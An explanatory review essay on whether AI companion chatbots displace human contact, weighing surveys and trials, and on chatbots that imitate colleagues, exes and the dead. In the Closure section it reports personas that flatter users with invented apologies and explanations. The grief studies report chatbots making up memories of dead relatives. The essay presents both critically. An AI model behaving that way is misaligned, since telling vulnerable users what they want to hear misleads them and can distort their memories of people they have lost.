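It is harder to say whether relief makes people more or less likely to seek company. Psychologists think the unpleasantness of loneliness is useful because it pushes people to call a friend or accept an invitation. A chatbot that eases loneliness every evening could weaken that push, or it could leave an anxious person calm enough to make the call. The drop in loneliness reported after 15 minutes with Jessie is consistent with either effect.

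## Do AI companions draw people away from one another?

The most common worry about AI companions is that people who use them will see less of their friends. People have limited free time and only so much they want to confide, and whatever they give to a chatbot might otherwise have gone to someone they know. This can happen even to someone who feels less lonely after talking to a chatbot.

### What each hypothesis predicts

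According to the displacement hypothesis, using an AI companion reduces a person's contact with other people. The simplest reason would be that time spent on the app leaves less time for friends. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes a slower process, in which people who get used to easy, low-pressure support from AI may grow more uncomfortable in real conversations, and lonelier later on.

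The stimulation hypothesis predicts that AI companions lead people to have more contact with one another. A shy user might rehearse an awkward conversation with a chatbot before having it with a person, or might enjoy talking to the chatbot and want to talk to people more.

The compensation hypothesis is that people who are already short of company turn to AI companions to make up for it. In a stronger version, they also end up better off.

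| Hypothesis | Who uses AI companions most | What happens when use rises | What happens if users lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | No prediction | Contact with people falls | Contact rises |
| Stimulation | No prediction | Contact rises | Contact falls |
| Compensation | People short of company | Contact stays the same, and loneliness may ease | Contact stays the same, and loneliness may return |

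More than one of these hypotheses can be true of the same person. A man might download an app because he has few friends (compensation) and then stop replying to the friends he has (displacement). Both hypotheses predict that heavy users will have less human company than other people, so a survey that questions everyone only once can't be used to distinguish between them.

A general decline in conversation wouldn't show that AI companions draw people away from one another, because the decline began long before ChatGPT. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, analysed 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short parts of their day. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, a total drop of 28%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato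 Chips*. Pfeifer suspects that typing replaced some of the lost speech.

### Who turns to a chatbot?

The evidence for at least the weaker version of compensation is fairly good. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Those with fewer relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app, and more willing to tell chatbots personal things.

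The link with companionship was weak, however. Companionship was the main reason for 11.8% of participants, and the published coefficient implies that this share rises by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in the number of confidants. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to give that reason, which the compensation hypothesis would not predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that many single people have plenty of friends.

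*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, adds evidence about timing from four surveys, over a year, of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. It also reports that, at each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as chatting regularly, seeking company or asking for advice on a life decision.

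Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they were. People who felt more isolated or were less connected tended to use chatbots more four months later. Because the two measures agree, this is the study's firmest result.

Whether such people benefit is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer confidants had lower well-being, as expected from other research, and that using chatbots for companionship neither narrowed the gap nor measurably widened it.

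They did find a difference when they looked at how intensively people used chatbots for any purpose. Stanford HAI describes this as a link between intense use and poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's own figures point the other way. For someone with an average number of confidants, each standard deviation of extra intensity went with well-being 0.25 points higher. The slope was steeper for people with fewer confidants:

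- one standard deviation below the average number of confidants: 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36
- one standard deviation above it: 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14

Heavy use was associated with higher well-being in both groups, and more strongly among people with few confidants. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substitution, because having many confidants made less difference to the well-being of heavy users. The data are equally consistent with saying that heavy use made more difference to people with few confidants, and neither description establishes that chatbots caused anything. The intensity scale also included statements such as being proud to tell people about one's chatbots, so it partly measured enthusiasm.

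### What follows a rise in use?

Folk and Dunn's more worrying result is that a rise in social chatbot use predicted a further rise in emotional isolation four months later, as measured by the single question. It did not predict a significant fall in social connection on the broader measure.

Dunn's explanation is that social connection, as the study measured it, is close to a stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so an effect would appear there first. This is reasonable, but a single question is a noisier measure than a full scale, and when two measures of roughly the same thing disagree, the more striking result isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

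Both measures also concern feelings, and a participant could feel more isolated while seeing as many people as before, which wouldn't be displacement.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews and a quasi-experiment on social media posts. A quasi-experiment compares people who took something up with similar people who didn't, without randomly assigning them to either group. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* gives the conclusion in its title. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, adds that the effects depend heavily on context. Posts are also an indirect measure of distress, because someone who writes about it more often may be feeling worse or may have become more willing to talk about it.

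### A displacement effect of 0.02

To test displacement properly, researchers have to measure contact with people as well as feelings about it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Living with AI Companions* by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, they asked how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week.

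The analysis works like a chain with two links. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, so a person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. Those who spent more time with people had higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.14. To estimate how much lower well-being goes with chatbot use by way of lost company, one multiplies the two:

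−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.0238, or about −0.02

The path of −0.024 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is tiny. Participants rated their well-being on a scale from 1 to 7, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the combined score. The path therefore amounts to about three hundredths of a point for each standard deviation of chatbot use. The association with in-person time is larger, at −0.17, and it matters more to anyone who cares about human contact for its own sake.

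In Zhang and colleagues' study, reduced in-person contact appears to account for a little over a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The rest of the link, an association of −0.06 after they took in-person time into account, narrowly missed statistical significance.

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey and hadn't asked about in-person contact a year earlier. Displacement is a fall in contact, which a single measurement can't show. A participant whose office had closed in the spring might have been seeing fewer people and chatting more with Character.AI as a result. She would contribute to the −0.17 in the same way as someone who had started skipping dinners to stay on the app.

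Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with well-being at the end, after controlling for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. To test whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys. Its link with later well-being was always negative, but it weakened as the simulated figure drew more on the first survey rather than the second. If chatbots gradually reduced well-being, earlier use should have predicted later well-being more strongly than it did. The pattern is easier to explain if people who feel bad at a given time also chat more at that time, although an effect that acts quickly and fades would look similar.

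The study also lost 63% of its participants, which adds further doubt. Most of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and lighter chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but that can't show what happened to contented heavy users who never came back. The follow-up data would also exclude anyone who dropped out because they had become absorbed in an app, or because they had made friends and lost interest in online surveys.

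Finally, the question about contact covered only time in person. A user who phones her sister every night would get no credit for it.

### When chance decides

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, as long as they randomise the factor being studied. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which differed in whether participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

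Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot rather than being randomly assigned a time. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, but individual averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Participants who talked longer were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising.

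Although the trial was randomised, the link it found between heavy chatbot use and loneliness is a correlation, so it doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. A participant who had a bad month, quarrelled with her husband and sat up late talking to ChatGPT would fit the same pattern.

The randomized comparisons showed much less. In the first version of the paper, people assigned a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than those assigned a text one, once the researchers held time spent constant. But the voices led people to talk longer, for 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text. Holding time constant therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually talkative text users, and random assignment doesn't make those two groups alike. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025),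 reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Across all nine groups, participants became a little less lonely over the four weeks and socialised a little less. Chatbots may have caused both changes by comforting people and replacing some of their time with friends. But every group used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and the changes may have come from the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

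In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had people talk to Replika daily for three weeks while a control group played word games. They measured loneliness and "social health", which covers satisfaction with friends, family and community, and asked participants whether the daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships. Replika had no significant effect on any of these.

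The trial also found little evidence that companion apps are unusually hard to stop using. Among participants who answered a survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. But the researchers had told these people to use Replika, and someone who seeks out a companion app may find it harder to stop.

The trial ended with about 78 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation. It can rule out a large effect of ten minutes a day on the average participant, but not a modest one. The researchers also did not record how many hours people spent with friends.

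The best randomised evidence that AI displaces human company comes from a trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who lost access to AI socialised more, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. But the participants had mostly used AI for work, so the trial supports the idea that people turn to AI instead of contacting colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about people who treat a Replika chatbot as a spouse.

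The results of these two trials are compatible. Guingrich and Graziano added ten minutes of chat to people's days, time they might otherwise have spent scrolling or watching television. Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people relied on for many things, so there was more for other people to replace. Participants who had just agreed to live without AI for two weeks may also have deliberately gone out more.

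### When a chatbot leads to a conversation

There is also some experimental support for the idea that AI can stimulate human contact. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half used AI to prepare for it, and half used AI for something unrelated. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had practised were more likely to have the conversation. They didn't rate it any worse, even though a flattering chatbot might have set them up for disappointment. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

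This is contact with a particular person, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire about feeling connected. But it doesn't show whether AI was the best preparation, because the other group didn't rehearse at all. Practising in front of a mirror might have worked as well. Some people would otherwise have asked a friend how to approach the conversation. For them, the chatbot may have replaced the talk with the friend while making the conversation they were preparing for more likely.

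In the Replika trial, people who talked to Replika had a stronger desire for connection after one week and again after two than people who played word games, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, and perhaps talking to a chatbot does increase that desire. But participants were rating statements such as "I want or need company right now", which don't specify human company. Agreeing with them could also mean that the chatbot had left participants unsatisfied.

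Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more benefit to their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was strong, at about 0.7 by the third week, but those users scored no better on the separate measure of social health. They may have noticed improvements that the scale was too coarse to detect, or people who liked the chatbot may have answered every question about it favorably.

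Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had daily emotional or social conversations with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Over the five weeks, participants grew more attached to the chatbot and also reported a stronger liking for spending time with other people. People can evidently become attached to a chatbot without losing their liking for human company, although liking company doesn't necessarily mean spending time with others.

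### Different users, opposite results

An average effect near zero could mean that chatbots hardly affect anyone's social life, or that some users withdraw while others become bolder and the two effects cancel out. Several studies suggest that users differ enough for the second explanation to be possible.

In the first study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users who chatted just as intensively, by 0.48 points on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The gap was larger among those who used the app more intensively and among those who confided in it more. Self-disclosure between people, by contrast, usually goes with closeness and well-being. The most personal conversations with the app often concerned emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. This helps to explain the pattern, since the people who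 confided most may already have been in the most trouble when they started using the app.

People who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, whether the researchers identified them by their stated main reason for use, their descriptions of the chatbot or the chats that 237 participants donated. The evidence that this gap was wider with intensive use or self-disclosure is weaker. Those patterns appeared only when the researchers went by people's main reason, and only about 133 participants gave companionship as theirs. Neither pattern was significant in the larger group, about half of the sample, who described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

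Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom used general-purpose assistants. They used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers about how close they felt to the AI, how useful they found it and whether they thought it could feel. They found five types of relationship, ranging from the 8% of users who treated the AI as an object to the 6.5% who had an intimate bond with it. Even those with an intimate bond were unsure, on average, whether the AI had feelings.

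The intimate group was the least lonely, at 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and the people who treated AI as an object were the loneliest, at 4.1. This is weak evidence against the displacement hypothesis, because the intimate group contained only about 30 people and a person's type accounted for just 4% of the variation in loneliness. Type accounted for 34% of the variation in how well people felt AI met their need for closeness and care. People can apparently get a good deal of closeness from an AI without being much less lonely in general.

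The closer people felt to their AI, the more they valued it as a tool. A study that divides people into those who want help and those who want company would therefore misclassify many of them.

Results from Asia are more favourable than those from Character.AI. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had little human contact. But the more emotionally dependent users were lonelier than other users. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, and the association was strongest among very lonely people.

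Companion apps may suit an isolated pensioner in Guangzhou better than a young American on Character.AI, but the studies differ in age, country, product and comparison group, so the difference in their results can't safely be attributed to any one of these. The American study included only Character.AI users and compared those who wanted company with those who wanted entertainment or something else. The Guangzhou study compared people who used AI for company with people who didn't. The same app, with the same effect on each user, could look harmful in one comparison and helpful in the other.

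Well-being can also improve while human contact declines. A study in the journal Psychology & Marketing found better mental health alongside worse offline ties, though the chatbots may not have caused either.

### The problem of selection

All the correlations above face the same objection, which is that people choose whether to use an AI companion and how much. That self-selection could produce the usual findings even if chatbots had no effect on their users.

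A survey could find that users of AI companions are lonelier than non-users even if the apps had no effect on anyone, because lonely people may be more likely to try them. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of whom are lonely. Half of the lonely adults try a companion app, as do one in ten of the other 800. Of the app's 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. Users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely.

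Surveys that follow people over time provide some evidence on whether chatbots displace human company, but loneliness can also deepen for other reasons. For example, a man's best friend might start a new relationship in March and have less time for him. He begins talking to a chatbot in April, and by August the friend has moved in with her partner and hardly calls. Surveys in April and August would record a rise in chatbot use and then a rise in isolation, as if the chatbot had displaced human company, even though the friend's relationship led to both. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events in participants' own lives, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, but these did not include a friend's new relationship or a slowly developing depression.

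Asking users directly doesn't solve the problem. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examines "self-attributed" displacement, meaning that users judge whether the app has reduced their offline social life. To do so, they still have to guess what their life would be like without the app.

Selection can also make chatbots look better than they are. Many people try a remedy when they feel at their lowest, and some of them would have recovered anyway, which makes the remedy seem more effective than it is. Outgoing people may also be quicker to try a new app and talk about it, and their active social lives could hide some harm. Folk and Dunn found that isolation grew after chatbot use rose, whereas natural recovery would have reduced it, which is slight evidence of a real effect. But their study also provides good evidence that lonelier people go on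 to use chatbots more, so selection must account for at least part of the correlation in every survey, though the surveys can't determine how much.

A randomized trial could test whether AI companions draw people away from one another. It would have to recruit people who already want a companion app, since results from paid volunteers who have never wanted one may not apply to them. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to get access at once and the other half to wait a year, with some other pleasant daily activity in the meantime. They would measure participants' contact with other people before the trial and every month afterwards, using questionnaires along with phone records or the kind of recorder in Pfeifer's studies. A second trial would pay established users to stop, because giving up a companion after two years may not simply undo the effects of starting.

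By the usual standards, a trial needs about 1,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, the size of the link that Zhang and colleagues found between chatbot use and in-person time. Detecting a difference in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations would take nearly 80,000. In-person time is therefore the better outcome for an affordable trial to measure, provided that access to the app changes people's chatbot use by a full standard deviation. A change that large may be difficult to produce, because a company can withhold its own app for a year but can't stop people in the waiting group from confiding in ChatGPT.

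Even such a trial would miss some of the people affected. When a user stays in with a chatbot, the friend who would have visited also loses her company. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that such losses could spread through families and communities. To detect them, researchers would have to randomise whole groups, such as student residences, and survey everyone in them, including those who have never used the app.

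## What happens when a chatbot imitates a particular person?

Jessie and Sam were invented personas. Some people instead want a chatbot to imitate somebody they know, such as a dead grandmother, a former boyfriend or a colleague who has just resigned. This makes it easier to say whom the chatbot might be replacing. But the person being imitated may never have agreed to it, and may still be alive and able to object.

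### From a short description to an archive

At its simplest, an imitation is a language model with a written prompt that describes whom to play. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, using what it has learned about how people in general write. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?*, a journalist describes giving Project December, a service for making chatbots that imitate people, a 100-word description of a father who had died 12 years earlier, along with about a dozen of his emails and letters. The chatbot mentioned "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounded more like a news story than like a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. But it did sound like him when the journalist asked why he had always been so selfish. It talked about having had to fight for his share and added, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive."

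With a larger archive, developers can choose between two methods. A retrieval system searches the person's real messages and returns the one that best fits the question. It can only repeat what the person wrote, perhaps in a misleading context, and can't answer questions about subjects they never mentioned. A generative system writes new sentences in the person's style, so it can answer any question, even if nobody knows what the person thought about it. *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) notes that new sentences may create a stronger sense of presence but also a greater risk of misrepresenting the person.

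People can now also work at home to turn an audio clip of somebody who has died into new messages in that person's voice, as Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Sound of Grief*.

More source material doesn't always make a chatbot a better imitation of a person. In *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*, the technology journalist Harry McCracken describes trying a chatbot of himself that drew on more than 5,000 of his articles, podcasts and posts. Much of this material concerned obsolete products, he writes, and the chatbot didn't know his opinion of current ones. A chatbot of the investor Keith Rabois did better and was as blunt about San Francisco as Rabois himself. Imitations seem to work best for opinions that a person has published often and hasn't changed. They have much less material about things people seldom write down, such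 as how a father behaved at breakfast.

### Colleague Skill

Colleague Skill, a free program that went viral in China in spring 2026, turns the traces a person leaves at work into instructions for an AI agent. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a whim that took under four hours to build, according to Ben Jiang's *Colleague Skill*. He wanted to save people repetitive work, for example when a colleague quits and leaves a pile of neglected documents.

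A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when it needs them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe how the program makes one. The user supplies a name and some material, which can include workplace chats, emails, documents and screenshots. A language model then goes through this material and writes two files:

- **The capability track** describes how the person works, including their procedures, standards and rules of thumb. For an engineer who reviews code, it might say to check authentication and the handling of sensitive data before anything minor.
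- **The behaviour track** describes how the person communicates, including their tone, favourite expressions and ways of dealing with other people.

An agent can load both tracks or only one, so a user can get the engineer's checklist without an imitation of her sarcasm.

The user can then correct the copy in ordinary language. If the user objects that "she would push back here", the program records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. If the correction is about work, the program instead rewrites the relevant part of the capability track. The program saves the old version first, so the user can restore it.

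These corrections bring the copy closer to the user's idea of the colleague, which may not be accurate. A manager who remembers an engineer as more agreeable than she was can make the copy more agreeable, and the engineer may never find out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can add the editor's bias to the copy. They don't claim that the copies are faithful or improve anybody's work, and they leave later studies to test whether a copied reviewer catches the same faults as the real one.

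The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that the program collected more than 6,600 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub in five days. By 28 May it had about 18,500, and its public gallery listed 215 skills. Those figures measure interest, but many of the people who starred the project may never have used it to copy anyone.

Much of the interest came from fear. Some employers had begun requiring staff to package their work into skills, and large technology companies were cutting jobs while investing in AI. One joke went, "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." In another, colleagues who had lost their jobs were still on the server, keeping everyone company. Other people objected that some colleagues would only make the AI worse.

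The jokes are good evidence that workers were uneasy, but they don't show that anyone lost a job to a copy. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues that the unwritten knowledge workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that employment contracts should define who may use it. *CounterPersona* (2026) proposes a technical defence against unauthorised copying, an "append-only" method that adds material without changing existing records. It also lists several similar copying tools, including Immortal-Skill and Anyone-to-Skill.

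Colleague Skill soon went beyond imitating colleagues. It has a setting for public figures and another for personal relationships. The relationship setting uses the same files but different instructions and stricter assumptions about consent and privacy. Other developers released "ex.skill" and "boss.skill". Zhou and colleagues warn that copies of friends and partners could lead to excessive attachment, the misuse of private chats and the simulation of people who haven't consented.

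The behaviour track matters more in private life than at work. A copy of an engineer can be useful with it switched off, but most people who wanted a copy of an ex-boyfriend would have little interest in one that didn't talk like him.

### A friend, a grandfather, a husband and an ex

After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in a car accident, Eugenia Kuyda released a chatbot in 2016 that answered questions with the most suitable sentences from his old messages. Her team later enabled it to write new messages in his style. Kuyda went on to found Replika, which some people have also used to imitate the dead. Because Mazurenko was dead, the chatbot could only have replaced other ways of remembering him, or conversations with people who also missed him.

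Dara Ladjevardian's case is less clear, because he describes a grandfather whose stroke had left him with very limited ability to communicate. His grandfather had been a successful businessman in Iran, fled after the 1979 revolution and started again in the United States. Ladjevardian was running a company alone, felt lonely and wanted his grandfather's advice, so he turned the older man's memoir into a chatbot and consulted it. He told McCracken that this was "therapeutic", although it also got him "canceled on Twitter". The experience led him in November 2022 to co-found Delphi, which sells experts a way to make chatbots of themselves.

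The chatbot gave Ladjevardian advice that his grandfather could no longer easily give. It would have replaced time with his grandfather only if Ladjevardian visited less because of it, and nothing in the account suggests that he did. Manevich and Haber think this danger is greater when the person is alive. They discuss a hypothetical chatbot that imitates someone with dementia as they were before the illness, and worry that a carer might come to prefer it to the person they care for.

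Ana Schultz, a 25-year-old widow in Illinois, used no archive to make a chatbot resemble her husband, Kyle, who died in February 2023. She gave Snapchat's My AI his name and made its avatar look like him. Kyle had done the cooking, and she now asks the chatbot for meal ideas. She calls it "a silly little thing" that helps her feel he is still with her in the kitchen, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The chatbot has no information about Kyle's cooking, so the resemblance comes almost entirely from her.

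The same article describes another widow, Danielle Jacobson, who talks to ChatGPT over dinner. She invented a boyfriend called Cole, who was "born out of being lonely", rather than recreating her husband Phil. Schultz's chatbot seems to be a way of remembering one man, while Jacobson's provides company that another person could also provide. If either of them is putting off new company, it is more likely to be Jacobson, even though her chatbot doesn't imitate a real person.

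A service called Closure imitates people who have broken off contact with the user, including former partners, friends, relatives and job recruiters. The user picks a type of relationship and answers a few questions, such as how they met and how things ended. When Samantha Cole tested it for 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*, every character apologised and then quickly changed the subject. She suggested another date to a man who had supposedly vanished after the first one, and the chatbot replied that it would love that. A character based on an invented abuser who had threatened to murder her opened by saying that he missed her.

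Closure's founder, Anna Iokhimovich, whose own fiancé had disappeared on her, says the personas are apologetic and never confrontational to avoid causing users further distress. One reviewer felt better after hearing "that very ex" explain himself. But Closure has no information about why he left, so it supplies an explanation the user might like to hear. A user who believes it may understand the breakup less well than before. An offer to get back together is also odd in a product meant to help people move on.

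### Holding on and letting go

Psychologists once commonly thought that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead. Since the 1990s, many have argued that a continuing bond, an inner relationship with the dead person, can be a normal part of grief. People keep up such bonds by visiting graves, looking at photographs or talking to the person in their heads. A chatbot that imitates the dead person could help by giving mourners a chance to say goodbye or settle an old quarrel.

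When people love somebody, the brain encodes the relationship as permanent, according to Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies grief. She describes grieving as the slow process of learning that the person is gone. A chatbot that answers every night in a dead husband's voice might interfere with that learning. O'Connor thinks an imitation could still be healing if the mourner remains aware that the person has died.

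These views are compatible, because a bond can continue after someone has accepted a death. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the dual-process model of grief, in which healthy mourners move back and forth between confronting the loss and rebuilding their lives, for example by learning new skills and forming new relationships. Talking to an imitation is part of confronting the loss. It would become harmful if it crowded out the rebuilding, which would be a form of displacement.

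Philosophers who study chatbots that imitate the dead often compare them to make-believe. A person can cry at a film without thinking that anybody has died, and Kuyda could talk to the Roman chatbot as if to Roman without forgetting that it was software. Joshua Barbeau, who made a chatbot of his dead fiancée, said he knew intellectually that it wasn't her, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing".

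People can lose sight of the make-believe, however. Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project, but part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. An imitation can also upset someone who isn't deceived by it. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, knew she was talking to an AI but still found it very distressing when the imitation of her dead partner told her he was "in hell".

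### What mourners report

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. In a 2023 study led by Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent, ten mourners said that chatbots had helped them in ways that people had not, partly because the chatbots never grew impatient with their grief. The researchers had expected users to withdraw from other people, but the mourners seemed more able to socialise normally, since they no longer worried about burdening anyone. Only five of them talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, according to Undark (2024), although Scientific American presents all ten as users of "digital ghosts". The others used chatbots in roles such as a friend. Most of the ten used the chatbots for less than a year.

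For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had spent between one month and two years talking to a chatbot that imitated a dead person. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. They worked hard to make the likeness accurate. One woman told the chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." When a chatbot imitating one man's uncle forgot things, the man attributed this to his uncle's age. Most reported relief. One woman, who felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, felt that the chatbot forgave her.

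The study's most unsettling finding is that these chatbots may distort memories of the dead. One participant showed the imitation of her grandmother an old photo, and it replied with a story about a windy day when the participant, as a child, had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. Another participant left her father's sternness out of his imitation and said she was gradually forgetting it. Families have always told flattering stories about the dead, but if a relative makes something up, someone else who was there can usually question it. That was less likely here because the conversations were mostly private.

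A third study, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), compared two chatbots based on somebody the participant had lost. Sixteen bereaved people chatted with each for about 20 minutes. One chatbot spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). A researcher relayed messages between the participants and GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies.

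Participants generally found the first-person version more vivid, though some preferred the distance of the third-person one. Many addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" in either version. Using the third person to keep mourners at a safe distance may therefore not work for everyone.

Tone mattered more to these mourners than facts. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A chatbot with the right tone could therefore persuade mourners of things that never happened, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that accuracy will protect them.

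Participants were largely positive after using the imitation only once, but several feared that they or a more vulnerable relative would come to rely on it. Some had lost the person more than 20 years earlier, and only two had lost them within the past year. O'Connor considers people in the first shock of loss especially vulnerable, since many already feel that the dead person is still present.

The three studies include only 47 people who talked to an imitation of someone who had died. All had chosen to try one, and people hurt by the experience may have been less willing to discuss it with a researcher. None of the studies can show how these people would have fared without the chatbot. Most mourners recover with time, so many users would feel better a year later even if the chatbot did nothing to help. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports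 that about 10% of people bereaved by a natural death, and 49% of those bereaved by an unnatural or traumatic one, develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning persists and disrupts daily life.

The main evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Manevich and Haber cite a study by Daiki Kawashima and colleagues in which bereaved people who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had more severe symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. But the study measured the wish for such a bond, and those who suffer most may wish for it most, whether or not they ever use a chatbot.

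### Could a trial settle it?

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether an imitation of a dead person helps or harms mourners. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026) reviews 30 articles, but these also cover online support groups, memorial pages, therapy over the internet and virtual reality. Hatherley and colleagues, who are optimistic about using imitations in therapy, call for empirical research because theory alone can't show whether such therapy works.

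Their optimism is based on an existing exercise called the "empty chair", in which a therapist asks the patient to speak to the dead person as if they were in the room, and then to switch places and answer for them. Studies have found that the exercise reduces symptoms of complicated grief. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a therapist could add a chatbot to the exercise, watch how the patient reacts and phase it out.

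The analogy is weakest when the chatbot replies as the dead person. In the empty-chair exercise, the patient has to work out what her mother would have said, and doing so may be what helps. With a chatbot, a language model does this for her. Hatherley and colleagues recognise this difference and say that the surprise of the reply could be useful or destabilising. A trial could compare the two by assigning patients to the exercise with or without the chatbot.

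One planned study comes fairly close to testing this. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research, describes a plan to treat nine people with prolonged grief using a deepfake, a synthetic video likeness, of the person who died. Researchers will first track each participant for five, six or seven weeks, chosen at random, and then give them three sessions with a therapist. If people improve when their treatment starts, whichever week that is, the passage of time is a less likely explanation. But participants get the therapist and the deepfake together, so the study can't separate their effects.

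Children may need to be studied separately. Manevich and Haber report that clinicians who work with children facing a parent's death had serious reservations about introducing AI tools to these children. A child who is still learning what death means may find it harder than Barbeau did to keep up the make-believe.

### Whose permission?

The dead can't object to how a chatbot imitates them, and few people have left instructions, so relatives usually decide for them. One of Li and Lan's participants, for example, chose to keep her grandmother's private affairs out of the chatbot because she believed families shouldn't spread their shame.

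Public figures have less protection. Soon after the Chinese education consultant Zhang Xuefeng died in March 2026, developers released imitations of him built from his interviews and writings. Critics called this "cyber tomb raiding". Several of the developers said the likeness was only 50 to 60% accurate. There is no agreed way to measure this, but if the developers are roughly right, students could be taking advice under Zhang's name that he would never have given.

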